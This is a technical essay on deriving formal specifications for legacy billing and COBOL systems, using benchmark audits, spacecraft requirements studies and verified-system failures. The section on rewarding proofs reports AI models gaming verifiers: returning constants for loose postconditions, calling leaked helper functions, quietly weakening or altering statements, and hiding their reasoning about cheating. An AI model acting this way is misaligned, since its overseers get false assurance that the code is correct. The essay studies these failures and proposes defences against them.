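Reference specifications written by people are less reliable than their use as a standard suggests. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems in Lean, counts a model's specification as correct only if it is provably equivalent to a human-written one. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents work through the benchmark and report any reference that looked wrong. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

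In 48 of the 80, the author had used Lean incorrectly. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the late fee, this mistake would turn "if the bill is 30 days overdue, the fee is 8.00" into "the bill is 30 days overdue and the fee is 8.00", which no program can guarantee for a bill on day 10. Another 21 references misread the English description. In 13 other problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reasonable reading.

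Attempting the proof exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification. Proving two specifications equivalent can also mislead. Sosso and colleagues point out that CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, and Claude passed it twice this way.

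The audit suggests a sensible way to use experts. The agents argued each case, often with a counterexample, and people who knew the problem judged the arguments, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided.

Comparing several drafts of a specification may also help, since a clause that only one draft lacks is worth checking. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36, of which 20 were missing guarantees. One, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array, although eleven specifications from five models did. Drafts that all come from the same code may still share its defects.

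Missing guarantees are hard to notice because the reviewer has nothing to object to. Consider this list:

- No fee is due on a balance under 100.00.
- No fee is due before day 30.
- The fee never exceeds 2% of the balance.

All three statements agree with the policy, so a reviewer who checks them line by line will approve them. The statements omit the cap and don't require the company to charge anyone, but the reviewer has to think of these requirements to notice that they are missing. By contrast, `days > 30` is written down, so anyone can compare it with the policy.

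*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers. The researchers added two wrong answers to some keys, removed two right ones from others, and asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5-14B, a small older model, caught 86% of the wrong answers and restored 15% of the missing ones. On an easier task that showed every candidate answer, GPT-5.1 caught 94% and restored 64%, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that were missing nothing. After allowing for these false alarms, the researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-5.1 was detecting omissions or just tended to add answers.

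The parallel with specifications is only partial, because a missing answer makes a key too strict, while a missing postcondition makes a specification too loose. Also, when the prompt stated a simple rule, the same family of models turned it into a program almost perfectly, so a model that has the complete policy should have little trouble writing the clause for the cap. The difficulty is noticing that a clause is missing when nothing in the text points to it. An engineer can reduce the risk by first listing the policy's rules and then finding the clause that covers each one. Bad examples and mutants also help because they expose a missing clause, for instance when the specification accepts a fee of 60.00.

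### Where the right answers come from

All of these checks except the vacuity test need a source of right answers outside the specification. Codeforces has its organisers' checkers, and CLEVER has a description of each problem. The owner of a legacy system may have only the old program, and recording its outputs as correct would also record any bugs as correct.

*VerusEval* got its correct results by running a reference program, and the experiment shows a limitation of that approach. Of the deliberate changes, 72 made a postcondition stricter than the reference while the verifier still accepted the code. The examples caught none of them, because the code already satisfied the extra requirement and no output from equivalent code could contradict it. "Branch 47 never charges a fee" is a requirement of this kind. Every bill the program has processed is consistent with it, whether or not the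 company intended the exemption.

Using mutants to generate wrong results has the same weakness. If an engineer changes `days <= 30` to `days < 30`, the mutant charges the correct fee of 8.00 on day 30. The method would label that fee as wrong because the old program charges 0.00. FAST's comparison with existing tests also fails if someone created those tests by saving the program's output.

The table shows how the misled late-fee rule would fare with each source of answers.

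| Check | Answers from the old program | Answers from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable precondition | Passes | Passes |
| Examples on day 30 | Passes, with 0.00 as the correct fee | Fails, because the fee should be 8.00 |
| Mutation testing | Passes, and rejects the repaired program | Fails, because it rejects a program that follows the policy |
| Back-translation or a judge | Passes when compared with the code | Should fail when compared with "at least 30 days" |

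Passing the checks in the middle column shows only that the specification describes the code well, which is enough for an equivalence proof.

Models can still choose good test inputs, even though they often get the expected results wrong. Chen and colleagues also had models write test suites for short programs from English descriptions. Of 164 suites by Qwen2.5-14B, 115 rejected a program known to be correct because an expected result was wrong. Even with reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote suites that rejected about a fifth of the correct programs. But after the researchers replaced the wrong expected results with a trusted program's output, the usable suites from Qwen2.5-14B caught about 94% of faulty programs.

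A legacy system has no trusted program to supply those results, so it makes sense for the model to choose the inputs and for people or independent records to supply the answers. For the late fee, the model could list bills on either side of each threshold, including some from branch 47. The engineer would send the list to the billing department with the fee column blank, because someone who sees 0.00 filled in for day 30 may just agree with it.

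## Settling whether a behaviour is a rule or a defect

When the billing department gets a list of test bills with the fee column blank, somebody has to work out what each customer should pay, and analysing the program further won't settle it. Imagine two companies that run the same late-fee program, which exempts customers of branch 47, and have identical records of its runs. At the first, a director agreed in writing to a permanent exemption, so it is a rule. At the second, a programmer added the exemption for a test and forgot to remove it, so it is a defect. A rule miner, language model or verifier that gets only the code and the records receives the same input from both companies, so any verdict it gives on the exemption is wrong for one of them.

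### Evidence from outside the code

A source is most useful if its author had authority over the rule and wrote without looking at what the program does. Few sources meet both conditions. The author of a manual, for example, may have run the program and described the result, in which case the manual agrees with the code only because it was copied from the program's behaviour. The table ranks the usual sources for a business rule from best to worst. The order is a rough judgement and would be different for a system with unusually careful tests or manuals.

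| Source | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, contracts and signed agreements | What the company must do, such as honour a promise to branch 47's customers | They often set only outer limits, and they expire or change |
| Approved policies | The rule as the responsible people stated it | They leave out exceptions and unusual cases |
| Change history | Who asked for a line, when, and sometimes why | Entries are terse, and the programmer may have misread the request |
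| Bug reports and complaints | That somebody thought a result was wrong, and how the company replied | People seldom report errors in their own favour |
| Corrections by staff | Which results the staff keep overriding | A correction may be a favour to one customer |
| Operators and former developers | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Memories fade, and people come to see whatever the program does as normal |
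| Manuals | What the company told staff or customers | The author may have copied the program's behaviour |
| Tests | Results that somebody wanted to protect | Somebody may have saved the program's output as the expected result |
| Comments and names | What a programmer believed the code did | They survive changes to the code and the policy |

Several weak sources that agree may still amount to one source. If the manual, the tests and a comment all put the first fee on day 31, the people who wrote them may all have taken that day from the same line of code.

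For an odd line like the exemption, the change history is probably the first place to look. In the MongoDB case described earlier, one recorded change was enough to show that the developers had chosen a weaker guarantee on purpose. However, a summary of a change often leaves out the exact rule, as *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) shows with recent software. The paper recovers specifications from sessions in which a developer builds software by talking to an AI assistant, and tests each one by having a second AI agent rebuild the change from it without seeing the original code.

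In one example, a developer had rewritten a tool that deletes leftover records. An agent working from the developer's own summary met 3 of 12 checks, while one working from the specification recovered from the whole conversation met all 12. The summary was specific, but it left out requirements such as skipping an account only when both of its lists are empty.

The prompt behind these specifications calls for "undiscoverable facts", such as thresholds and contracts that nobody could infer from the codebase. The company's choice of 30 days is one. The owner of a billing system from the 1990s has no transcript, but it is worth searching for the nearest equivalent: emails, minutes and ticket discussions from the time of a change. Paltenghi and Chandra treat whatever the developer accepted during the session as intended, so a mistake the developer overlooked can end up in the specification even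 with a full transcript.

Complaints and staff corrections are good evidence of overcharging but poor evidence of undercharging, because undercharged customers rarely complain. Twenty years without a complaint about day 30 is therefore almost no evidence that the free day was intended.

### Requirements that people missed or misunderstood

An engineer who asks colleagues what an old system should do is doing requirements engineering, the work of finding out what people need from a system. Engineers usually do this before building the system. Some of the best evidence on how requirements engineering goes wrong comes from spacecraft projects, because they record every anomaly and investigate its cause.

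Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during integration and testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes' software. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. Others involved a missing operation, often a check that input data was reasonable, or a faulty interface with another component.

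Another group, which Lutz called conditional faults, nearly always involved a wrong value in a condition or limit. These faults had a 73% chance of being safety-related. `days > 30` is a fault of this type, although it doesn't affect safety.

Lutz then looked for the human mistakes behind the faults. Interface faults came mostly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams. The rest arose mainly because people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, a requirement was missing altogether. Two decades later, NASA (2013) published an account of a similar review, which traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or interface was meant to do, and few to coding errors.

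The missing requirements matter most for a legacy system. An engineer can ask everyone in the billing department for the rules on late fees and still miss a case, because nobody ever stated a rule for it.

People can also be wrong about rules that do exist. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, studied 326 anomaly reports from testing the Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Spacecraft staff file such a report whenever the software surprises them, whether or not it is at fault. In 90 cases, the investigation uncovered a new requirement or a misunderstanding of an existing one:

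| Outcome | Testing | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, met by changing the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement, met by changing an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Software was right, documentation improved | 5 | 3 |
| Software was right, nothing changed | 22 | 4 |

In 34 of the 90 cases, the software was correct and people had misunderstood what it was required to do. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected the software to reject them. Instead, the commands ran when the component restarted, as required. The 34 cases don't give a general rate, since most of the 515 reports fall outside these four groups. But if trained engineers with written requirements can mistake a rule for a defect this often, a billing clerk's surprise at branch 47 is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the branch is defective.

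Vocabulary caused some of the confusion. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. Similarly, two people can agree that a fee starts when a bill is "30 days overdue" even though only one of them counts the due date as day 1. A question with real dates avoids this, such as "If a bill was due on 1 March and is still unpaid on 30 March, is there a fee?"

Sometimes the rule is in a procedure that people follow, not in the software. One spacecraft performed a manoeuvre twice because somebody had loaded a program into memory that was still in use, and the project team responded with a new loading procedure. Lutz and Mikulski warn that relying on such procedures is risky on long missions, because staff leave and take their knowledge of the requirement with them. Business systems have the same problem. If a clerk adds the missing day-30 fees by hand every Friday, an engineer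 who corrects the program without knowing this will cause the company to charge those customers twice.

Evidence from business software is broader but less detailed. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) analyses a 2014–15 survey of 228 companies in ten countries about 21 known problems with requirements. Respondents in Austria and Brazil both put incomplete or hidden requirements among the most critical problems. The German research institute fortiss likewise attributes most difficulties to incorrect, missing, inconsistent or ambiguous requirements. A survey is weaker evidence than the anomaly reports because it collects opinions about causes and doesn't trace individual faults, but its findings are consistent with them.

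Requirements can stay hidden because people don't mention what they take for granted, which requirements engineers call tacit knowledge. Asking about concrete cases therefore works better than asking for the rule, even when the person knows the rule well. An experienced clerk who is asked for the late-fee rules might recite the policy, but on seeing a bill for 400.00 from branch 47 that is 40 days overdue, might immediately say that those customers never pay a fee, and perhaps remember why.

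People with a stake in the system may also want different things. The billing department may want the fee charged on day 30, while customer service has been telling callers that they have a full 30 days before any fee. Both can be sincere and well informed, so more interviews won't make their answers match, and someone with authority over both departments has to choose.

### When no old intention settles the matter

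People can come to depend on a behaviour even if it is a proven mistake. Hyrum's law is the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) gives examples from a widely used compiler framework, where code comes to rely on the order in which a table stores its entries or a sorting routine leaves equal elements. No specification fixes either order, so a new version of a library can legitimately change it, which changes the compiler's output.

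Suppose the company retries failed card payments on day 30 and tells customers they'll owe nothing extra if the retry succeeds. Whoever set this up had noticed that the program adds no charge that day. The comparison was originally a programmer's mistake, but the company's promise now depends on it, and charging from day 30 would penalise customers who did what the company asked.

Hyrum's law predicts that people will depend on a behaviour, but it doesn't oblige an owner to preserve it forever. The company could move the retry to day 29 and then correct the program. The engineer's job is to find out who relies on the current result before anyone decides whether to change it.

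Intentions also change. Perhaps the company once charged from day 31, changed the policy to day 30 in 2009, and never updated the program. In that case, the code was correct until 2009 and has been wrong since. A specification for next month's bills should follow the current policy, but a court examining a bill from 2005 would care about the old one. So a specification may need to state the dates it applies to.

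For some cases, no intention has ever existed. The policy charges 2% of the balance on "any bill of 100.00 or more". Suppose a customer pays 50.00 of a 140.00 bill and still owes 90.00 after 40 days. The fee is 1.80 if the 100.00 minimum applies to the original bill, but zero if it applies to the remaining balance, as it does in the program. The people who wrote the policy may never have thought about part payments.

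A specification is faithful when Beh(S) = Beh(R), but in a case like this Beh(R) is undefined until somebody chooses the intended behaviour. Searching the code or the archives can't uncover an intention that nobody had. A tool that reports a "recovered" rule for part payments has either invented it or copied what the program happens to do. In such cases, the company decides the specification rather than recovering it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that AI can help people formalise what they want, but that "we need to know what we want".

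One objection is that a sensible reader can often infer what the policy's writers would have said. The smallest fee under the policy is otherwise 2.00, which suggests that the company didn't want to bother collecting less, so the minimum should apply to the amount still owed. This is a good argument, and a language model could well produce it, but it only supports a proposal. The writers might equally have wanted to spare customers whose bills were small to begin with, and the company will have to defend whichever reading it adopts to its customers.

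Spacecraft projects make such decisions routinely. On one mission a damaged solar array couldn't deploy properly, and on another a cloud of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft. In both cases the engineers wrote new software requirements because no earlier document could have covered the event. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski criticise the habit of assuming that a project can finish discovering its requirements at the start.

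### Keep, correct or undecided

An engineer can handle recovered rules, changed rules and missing rules with one procedure, since in each case a responsible person has to approve the result:

1. List the disagreements. These include clauses the verifier rejected, bills on which two drafts of the specification differ, modules that use different thresholds, and every place where the program departs from a written policy. An exemption that no document explains belongs on the list too.
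2. Put each disagreement to an accountable person as a concrete case, with dates and amounts. This should be somebody who can change the policy and will have to answer for the result. Clerks, operators and former developers supply evidence but shouldn't have to make the decision. Ask what the result should be before revealing what the program does, then show the program's result and list the people and programs that rely on it.
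3. Record whether to keep the behaviour, correct it or leave it undecided. Include the reason, the evidence, the person's name and the date.
4. Write the decision into the specification and run the verifier again.

The reason in step 3 matters because without it the next engineer will face the same unexplained line. An engineer who reads "Keep, because of the 1998 agreement" will know that the decision lapses if the agreement does, whereas "keep" alone would explain no more than `branch == 47` did.

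For the late-fee program, assume that the engineer has found no card retry on day 30 and no clerk who adds fees by hand. The record could then look like this:

| | Day 30 | Branch 47 | Part payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 400.00 from branch 46, due 1 March, unpaid on 31 March | 400.00 from branch 47, 40 days overdue | 140.00 from branch 46, 90.00 still owed after 40 days |
| Program charges | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
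| Evidence | The policy and the reminder letters both start on day 30 | The policy has no exemption, but nobody has searched the old contracts | The policy fits both readings |
| Decision | Correct: charge 8.00 | Undecided | Keep |
| Reason | The policy is current and nothing relies on the free day | The exemption may be a contractual promise, and the legal department is checking | The company doesn't want to collect fees under 2.00 |

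The decision on day 30 covers future bills. Whether to pursue customers who paid nothing in earlier years is a separate question, and most companies would probably leave them alone.

The decisions translate into a short specification:

```
function PolicyFee(balance: int, days: int): int
{
  if balance < 10000 || days < 30 then 0
  else if balance * 2 / 100 > 5000 then 5000
  else balance * 2 / 100
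}

ensures branch != 47 ==> fee == PolicyFee(balance, days)

// UNDECIDED: matches the old program until the legal department replies
ensures branch == 47 ==> fee == OldFee(balance, days, branch)
```

The specification includes the decision on part payments by defining `balance` as the amount the customer still owes. The old program fails the first `ensures` clause on day 30. Once the engineer changes `days <= 30` to `days < 30`, the program satisfies both clauses.

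The earlier version of this specification used a precondition to exclude branch 47. It made no false claim about the branch, but a rewrite that accidentally started charging those customers would still have passed. The second clause prevents this by requiring the rewrite to match the old program while the question is open. If the comment is lost, a later reader could mistake the clause for an approved rule, so anyone who publishes the proof should list the undecided clauses separately.

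If the lawyers find an agreement, the decision becomes "keep", and the second clause can require a fee of 0.00. If they find nothing, somebody still has to decide whether to keep the exemption. Customers of branch 47 have not paid the fee for years and may count on not paying it, so the company could reasonably keep the exemption even if it began as a mistake.

### Business rules extracted from COBOL

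The largest collections of undocumented rules are probably in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 that banks, insurers and governments still use. GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed 69 old federal systems and found 11 most in need of modernisation, eight of which use outdated languages. Fewer and fewer people can maintain COBOL and assembly code. Many organisations now use language models to extract the rules from such code. There seems to be no official audit yet of how well this works, so the evidence comes mainly from people who build or use the tools.

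The most detailed account, *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026), covers a financial system with 881 programs and about 3.4 million lines of code. A conventional parser works out the structure of each program and how data moves through it. A language model then turns these facts into rules in plain English, and the tool links every rule to the lines of code that support it. Analysts accept or edit the results.

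To check the rules, specialists in old mainframe systems helped choose 158 of the programs and compiled 984 reference rules. Two specialists judged a sample of the extracted rules, and a third settled their disagreements. The tool's precision, the share of sampled rules the reviewers accepted as correct, was 93%. The reviewers compared the rules with a manual analysis of the code, so this figure measures how accurately the tool extracts rules from the COBOL code, not whether anyone wanted those rules.

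The paper calls the extracted rules "review candidates, not approved policies" and requires people to validate them before use. It reports that, over the whole system, the tool made slightly more errors than manual analysis (5,950 compared with 5,492) but cut the analysis time from about 10,900 hours to 3,300.

Some of the time saved could be spent deciding which behaviours are rules and which are defects. If the sampled programs were typical, the whole system would contain roughly 5,500 rules, and discussing each one with an accountable person for ten minutes would take about 900 hours. Only the rules that conflict with another source need this discussion, so the actual time should be much lower.

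Academic studies are smaller and also use the code as their standard. *A-COBREX* (2025) tested a rule finder on 27 COBOL programs in which people had marked the business rules, and the tool found 74% of those rules. A missed rule is worse here than a badly worded one, because nobody will think to ask about it. *LLM Vs Rule Based* compares the output of COBRAIN, a language-model tool, with that of an older rule-based tool and with a set of rules compiled by hand. It also considers whether non-technical people can understand the results, which matters a great deal if they are to make the decisions.

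In government projects, the usual check is expert review. California's Department of Motor Vehicles extracted rules with IBM's tools, according to a GovTech article sponsored by IBM. A language model rewrote the extracted logic in business English, and spreadsheets showed the results beside the original code so that experts could compare them. Stanley's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI* describes a US Air Force team that goes further, using language models to turn COBOL into Java.

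A model that has only the code can explain what branch 47 does, but not who asked for the exemption. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Mudrovcic, an IT consultant whose team used AI on a European agency's pension system, likening the AI to a "very wise old colleague who knows everything". That comparison is too generous for branch 47, because an old colleague might remember who asked for the exemption.

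Where in the process the review happens can matter as much as who does it. In *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, Grynets, Piznak and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems (2026) have a model translate old code into a neutral description in ordinary language, then generate new code from that description. A person can correct the description before the new code is generated, which is a natural moment to decide whether the day 30 behaviour is a rule or a defect. But this correction is optional, and the automatic check compares the description with the old code. If the behaviour is a defect and nobody corrects it, the new program will have it too.

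Working from the policy as well as the code would expose more disagreements. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports on using language models to turn public benefits policies into software. The models did better when the prompts were detailed and the policy's logic was simple, and people still had to review the output. An engineer could have one model extract the late-fee rule from the policy and another extract it from the code, then add every difference to the list for step 1.

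*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) starts instead with an expert's explanation of how a business process works. A language model turns the explanation into rules, and software calculates how often each rule applies in the recorded data and how often it holds. The expert then sees these figures and can revise the explanation. This is a good way to discover forgotten exceptions, but it is risky if the aim is a specification. An expert who correctly says that fees start on day 30 will see that no recorded bill follows this rule, and may change the explanation to match the data. Keeping the expert's first answer would at least let whoever has to decide see the conflict.

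### Models that ask before they decide

Language models tend to guess when they should ask. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models wrote code without seeking clarification in more than 63% of ambiguous cases. The same survey describes ClarifyGPT, a method that generates several programs from one request, treats differences between them as a sign of ambiguity, and then asks the user about it. ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python exercises from 70.96% to 80.80%.

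Those figures come from old models. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ambiguous requests. At each turn, the model can only write a program or ask one question. A model working from legacy code may guess even more often, since the code always supplies an answer.

Similar methods now exist for specifications. *ClarifySTL* (2026) deals with requirements about how signals change over time. A model writes several formal versions of one requirement, and the system translates them back into English and compares the translations with each other and with the original. The model uses the differences to write a question for the user. The user can reply that the requirement wasn't ambiguous. If an answer doesn't resolve the difference, the system asks the user to restate what they meant.

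*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) comes closest to what a legacy system needs. Its tool, Monty, translates an English sentence about a Java method into a formal condition. A model proposes several translations, and Monty scores each for how well it matches the sentence. Monty also runs the method on generated inputs to check whether the code satisfies each translation. It then keeps the best translation that the code satisfies and the best that it violates, finds an input where they differ, and asks the user which result is right.

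It is important to keep the second translation, because the generation loops described earlier discard any clause that the code contradicts, and that clause may be the evidence of a defect. Suppose an old memo reads "charge the fee after 30 days". One translation is `days > 30`, which the late-fee program satisfies, and another is `days >= 30`, which it violates. Monty's approach would lead to the question of whether the fee on a bill for 400.00 should be 0.00 or 8.00 on day 30, which the accountable person can answer without reading any code.

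On 541 tasks from 22 Java classes, Monty made wrong translations less common. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. However, a program that had the correct translation answered every question in place of real users, so its answers always matched what was intended and never contradicted each other.

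A billing manager may not know the answer, or may know it but lack the authority to decide. A tool for legacy systems would therefore need to accept "undecided" as a reply and pass the question to someone else. It would also need questions from other sources, because Monty starts from a sentence that somebody wrote. If no memo mentions branch 47, Monty has nothing to translate, and the question about the exemption has to come from the code.

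## How a wrong specification becomes false assurance

Suppose nobody asks the billing department about day 30. A language model infers the late-fee specification from the code and copies `days > 30`. The verifier accepts the program, and a status page lists the module as "verified". Every step of the proof is sound, but most readers of that page will take "verified" to mean that customers pay the right fee.

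False assurance means that people trust the system more than its proof justifies, and the harm depends on what they do next. The company may stop its monthly spot check of late bills, since the proof covers every bill and the spot check covers only fifty. An auditor with little time will look at the unproved modules first. If a new programmer later reads the policy and changes the program to charge from day 30, the verifier will reject the correction, and the programmer may well undo it. The defect is now harder to find and fix than it was before the proof.

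### How many proved modules are wrong

Suppose a company has 100 modules, of which 80 do what the owners intended and 20 don't. A model writes one specification for each, and the verifier accepts 64 of the correct modules and 5 of the faulty ones. Of the 69 proved modules, 5 are wrong, or about 7%, compared with 20% of all the modules. A proof here is evidence that a module does what the owners intended, but much weaker evidence than the word "proof" suggests.

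The verifier also failed to accept 31 modules, including 15 of the 20 faulty ones. That list is much of the value of the exercise, and an agent told to get everything verified will nearly empty it. Suppose the agent writes a new specification after each rejection, up to ten attempts in total, and each attempt independently has the same chance of acceptance as before, 80% for a correct module and 25% for a faulty one. A faulty module fails all ten attempts with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, so on average about 18.9 of the 20 will be accepted.

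| Attempts allowed | Correct modules proved | Faulty modules proved | Share of proved modules that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 76.8 | 8.8 | 10% |
| 3 | 79.4 | 11.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 16% |
| 10 | 80.0 | 18.9 | 19% |

After ten attempts, the company has proved almost everything, but 19% of what it has proved is wrong, close to the original 20%. The harm comes from changing the specification between attempts. An agent can safely retry the *proof* of a fixed specification repeatedly, because a faulty program never satisfies a faithful specification.

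Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A model that copies or detects a defect on one attempt will probably do the same on the next. If every attempt on a module had the same outcome, retries would change nothing and the share would stay at 7%. But feedback from the verifier identifies the clause that the code breaks, so each new draft is likely to fit the code better than the last, and faulty modules may pass sooner than in the table. The share could exceed 20% if some correct modules never pass because their proofs are too hard. With 60 correct and 19 faulty modules proved, it would be 24%.

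The result also depends on the share of modules that were faulty at the start. If half were faulty, a single attempt at the same rates would leave 24% of the proved modules wrong. The 25% acceptance rate for faulty modules is close to what Wang and colleagues measured for a weak model on loop-free programs. The checks described earlier should lower that rate.

A second model that reviews a specification may make the same mistakes as the first. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built two separate checkers for each format they handled. Disagreements between the checkers exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the paper warns that building two checkers doesn't make their errors independent, and that specifications and reviews are especially prone to shared errors.

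The harm from the wrong proofs depends on whether testing continues. Suppose tests find 60% of faulty modules, whether or not the verifier has accepted them, and engineers find every fault in the modules that remain unproved.

| What the company does | Faulty modules that reach customers |
|---|---|
| Tests everything, proves nothing | 8 |
| Makes one proof attempt, tests everything | 2 |
| Makes one proof attempt, doesn't test proved modules | 5 |
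| Makes up to ten attempts, tests everything | 7 or 8 |
| Makes up to ten attempts, doesn't test proved modules | 19 |

The company in the last row would have done better without any proofs. The 60% is probably too high for faulty modules that verified, since a fault that looks normal to a model may look normal to a tester too. The good result in the second row requires engineers to investigate 31 modules, 16 of which are fine. That extra work makes it very tempting to let the agent try again.

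### Why rewarding proofs favours weaker statements

Suppose specification S₁ is stronger than S₂, so that Beh(S₁) ⊆ Beh(S₂). Every program that satisfies S₁ also satisfies S₂, but the reverse need not hold. Anyone who can edit the specification can therefore raise their success rate by weakening it, even without intending to deceive. For example, if an agent drafts both the faithful late-fee rule and "the fee is between 0.00 and 50.00", and keeps whichever one passes, it keeps the weak one.

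Training can teach a model to exploit a flawed specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards when Dafny accepted its programs. Some tasks had such loose postconditions that a constant satisfied them, and the model learned to return constants. Other tasks accidentally included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier worked correctly in both cases. The model in this experiment could only exploit specifications that came with the tasks, but a model that infers a legacy system's specification can introduce the loose postcondition itself.

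Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug. They also cite a benchmark in which all the models trained to translate mathematics into formal statements sometimes quietly altered a false statement. The models best at translating true statements did this most, so a better translator may be more likely to hide a mistake that somebody needs to see.

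One defence is to have something other than the verifier decide what counts as success. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an audit can reject work that the verifier accepted. The audit examines the work, not the model's reasoning, because earlier research found that penalising models for reasoning openly about cheating teaches them to hide it.

For a legacy system, a simple version of this defence is to freeze the top-level preconditions and postconditions before the proof starts. The agent can then change loop invariants and lemmas freely, but a person has to approve any change to the top-level conditions.

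### What failed in verified systems

Real failures have several causes, and a better specification would prevent only some of them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

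| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program had passed |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi discarded its old snapshot before safely saving the new one, so a crash could lose data |

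More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive.

*MutDafny* (2025), which describes a tool for testing specifications, cites all 16 bugs as confirmation that specifications can be wrong. Only two were in specifications, and neither made the existing programs misbehave. However, the IronFleet case shows how a gap in a specification could hide a bug. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet had code to discard the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a billing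 system, a duplicate request could result in a second fee.

The developers replied that they already knew about the gap, and that the consistency property they had set out to prove doesn't include discarding duplicates. They added a comment saying so. Their specification therefore matched what they meant but guaranteed less than many users would expect.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the proved protocols to redundancy. A mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake. If an engineer writes the late-fee specification from the policy and gets the cap wrong, the proof attempt will still expose the error on day 30. Inferring the specification from the code removes this protection, because a defect copied into the specification matches the one in the code. The record of systems like IronFleet is therefore weak evidence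 about legacy systems with inferred specifications.

#### A missing property in Wi-Fi security

In 2017, researchers disclosed KRACK, an attack on the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2, although others had proved the protocol's main components secure years earlier. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point and installs a fresh encryption key after the third. If the device's reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key. This resets a counter that has to be different for every packet. An attacker who forces the reset can use the repeated counter values to decrypt packets.

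The existing proofs had shown that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake messages. Both properties still hold during the attack. The models behind the proofs didn't include key installation, so nobody had proved that a device installs the key only once. Proving that a device follows the standard wouldn't have helped either, because the weakness was in the standard itself.

The proofs covered the handshake and the encryption separately, but the attack exploits how they interact. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack, covering several of the protocol's mechanisms together. A company that proves its legacy modules correct one at a time can likewise miss flaws in how they interact.

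#### An old requirement on a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Confidence in its guidance software came from tests and earlier flights, not from a formal proof, but the failure is still the best-known example of an old specification applied in a new environment. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation, whose software was taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

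Part of this software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no use for the feature, but the engineers kept it because the software worked. On the new rocket's trajectory, a number related to horizontal motion grew too large for the program to convert. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software, so the rocket lost both units.

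The supplier had followed its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. That omission was also the main reason nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, and the Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. The omission had therefore weakened both the design and the tests meant to check it. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the failure to "specification and design errors" in the software.

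Recovering the original intention perfectly wouldn't have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. The old requirement was right for Ariane 4, but the assumptions about the environment, which Jackson calls E, had changed. The engineers had also left three risky conversions unprotected, reasoning that the values would stay within safe limits. The Board found no justification for this in the source code, so a later reader couldn't have learned from the code which assumption to recheck.

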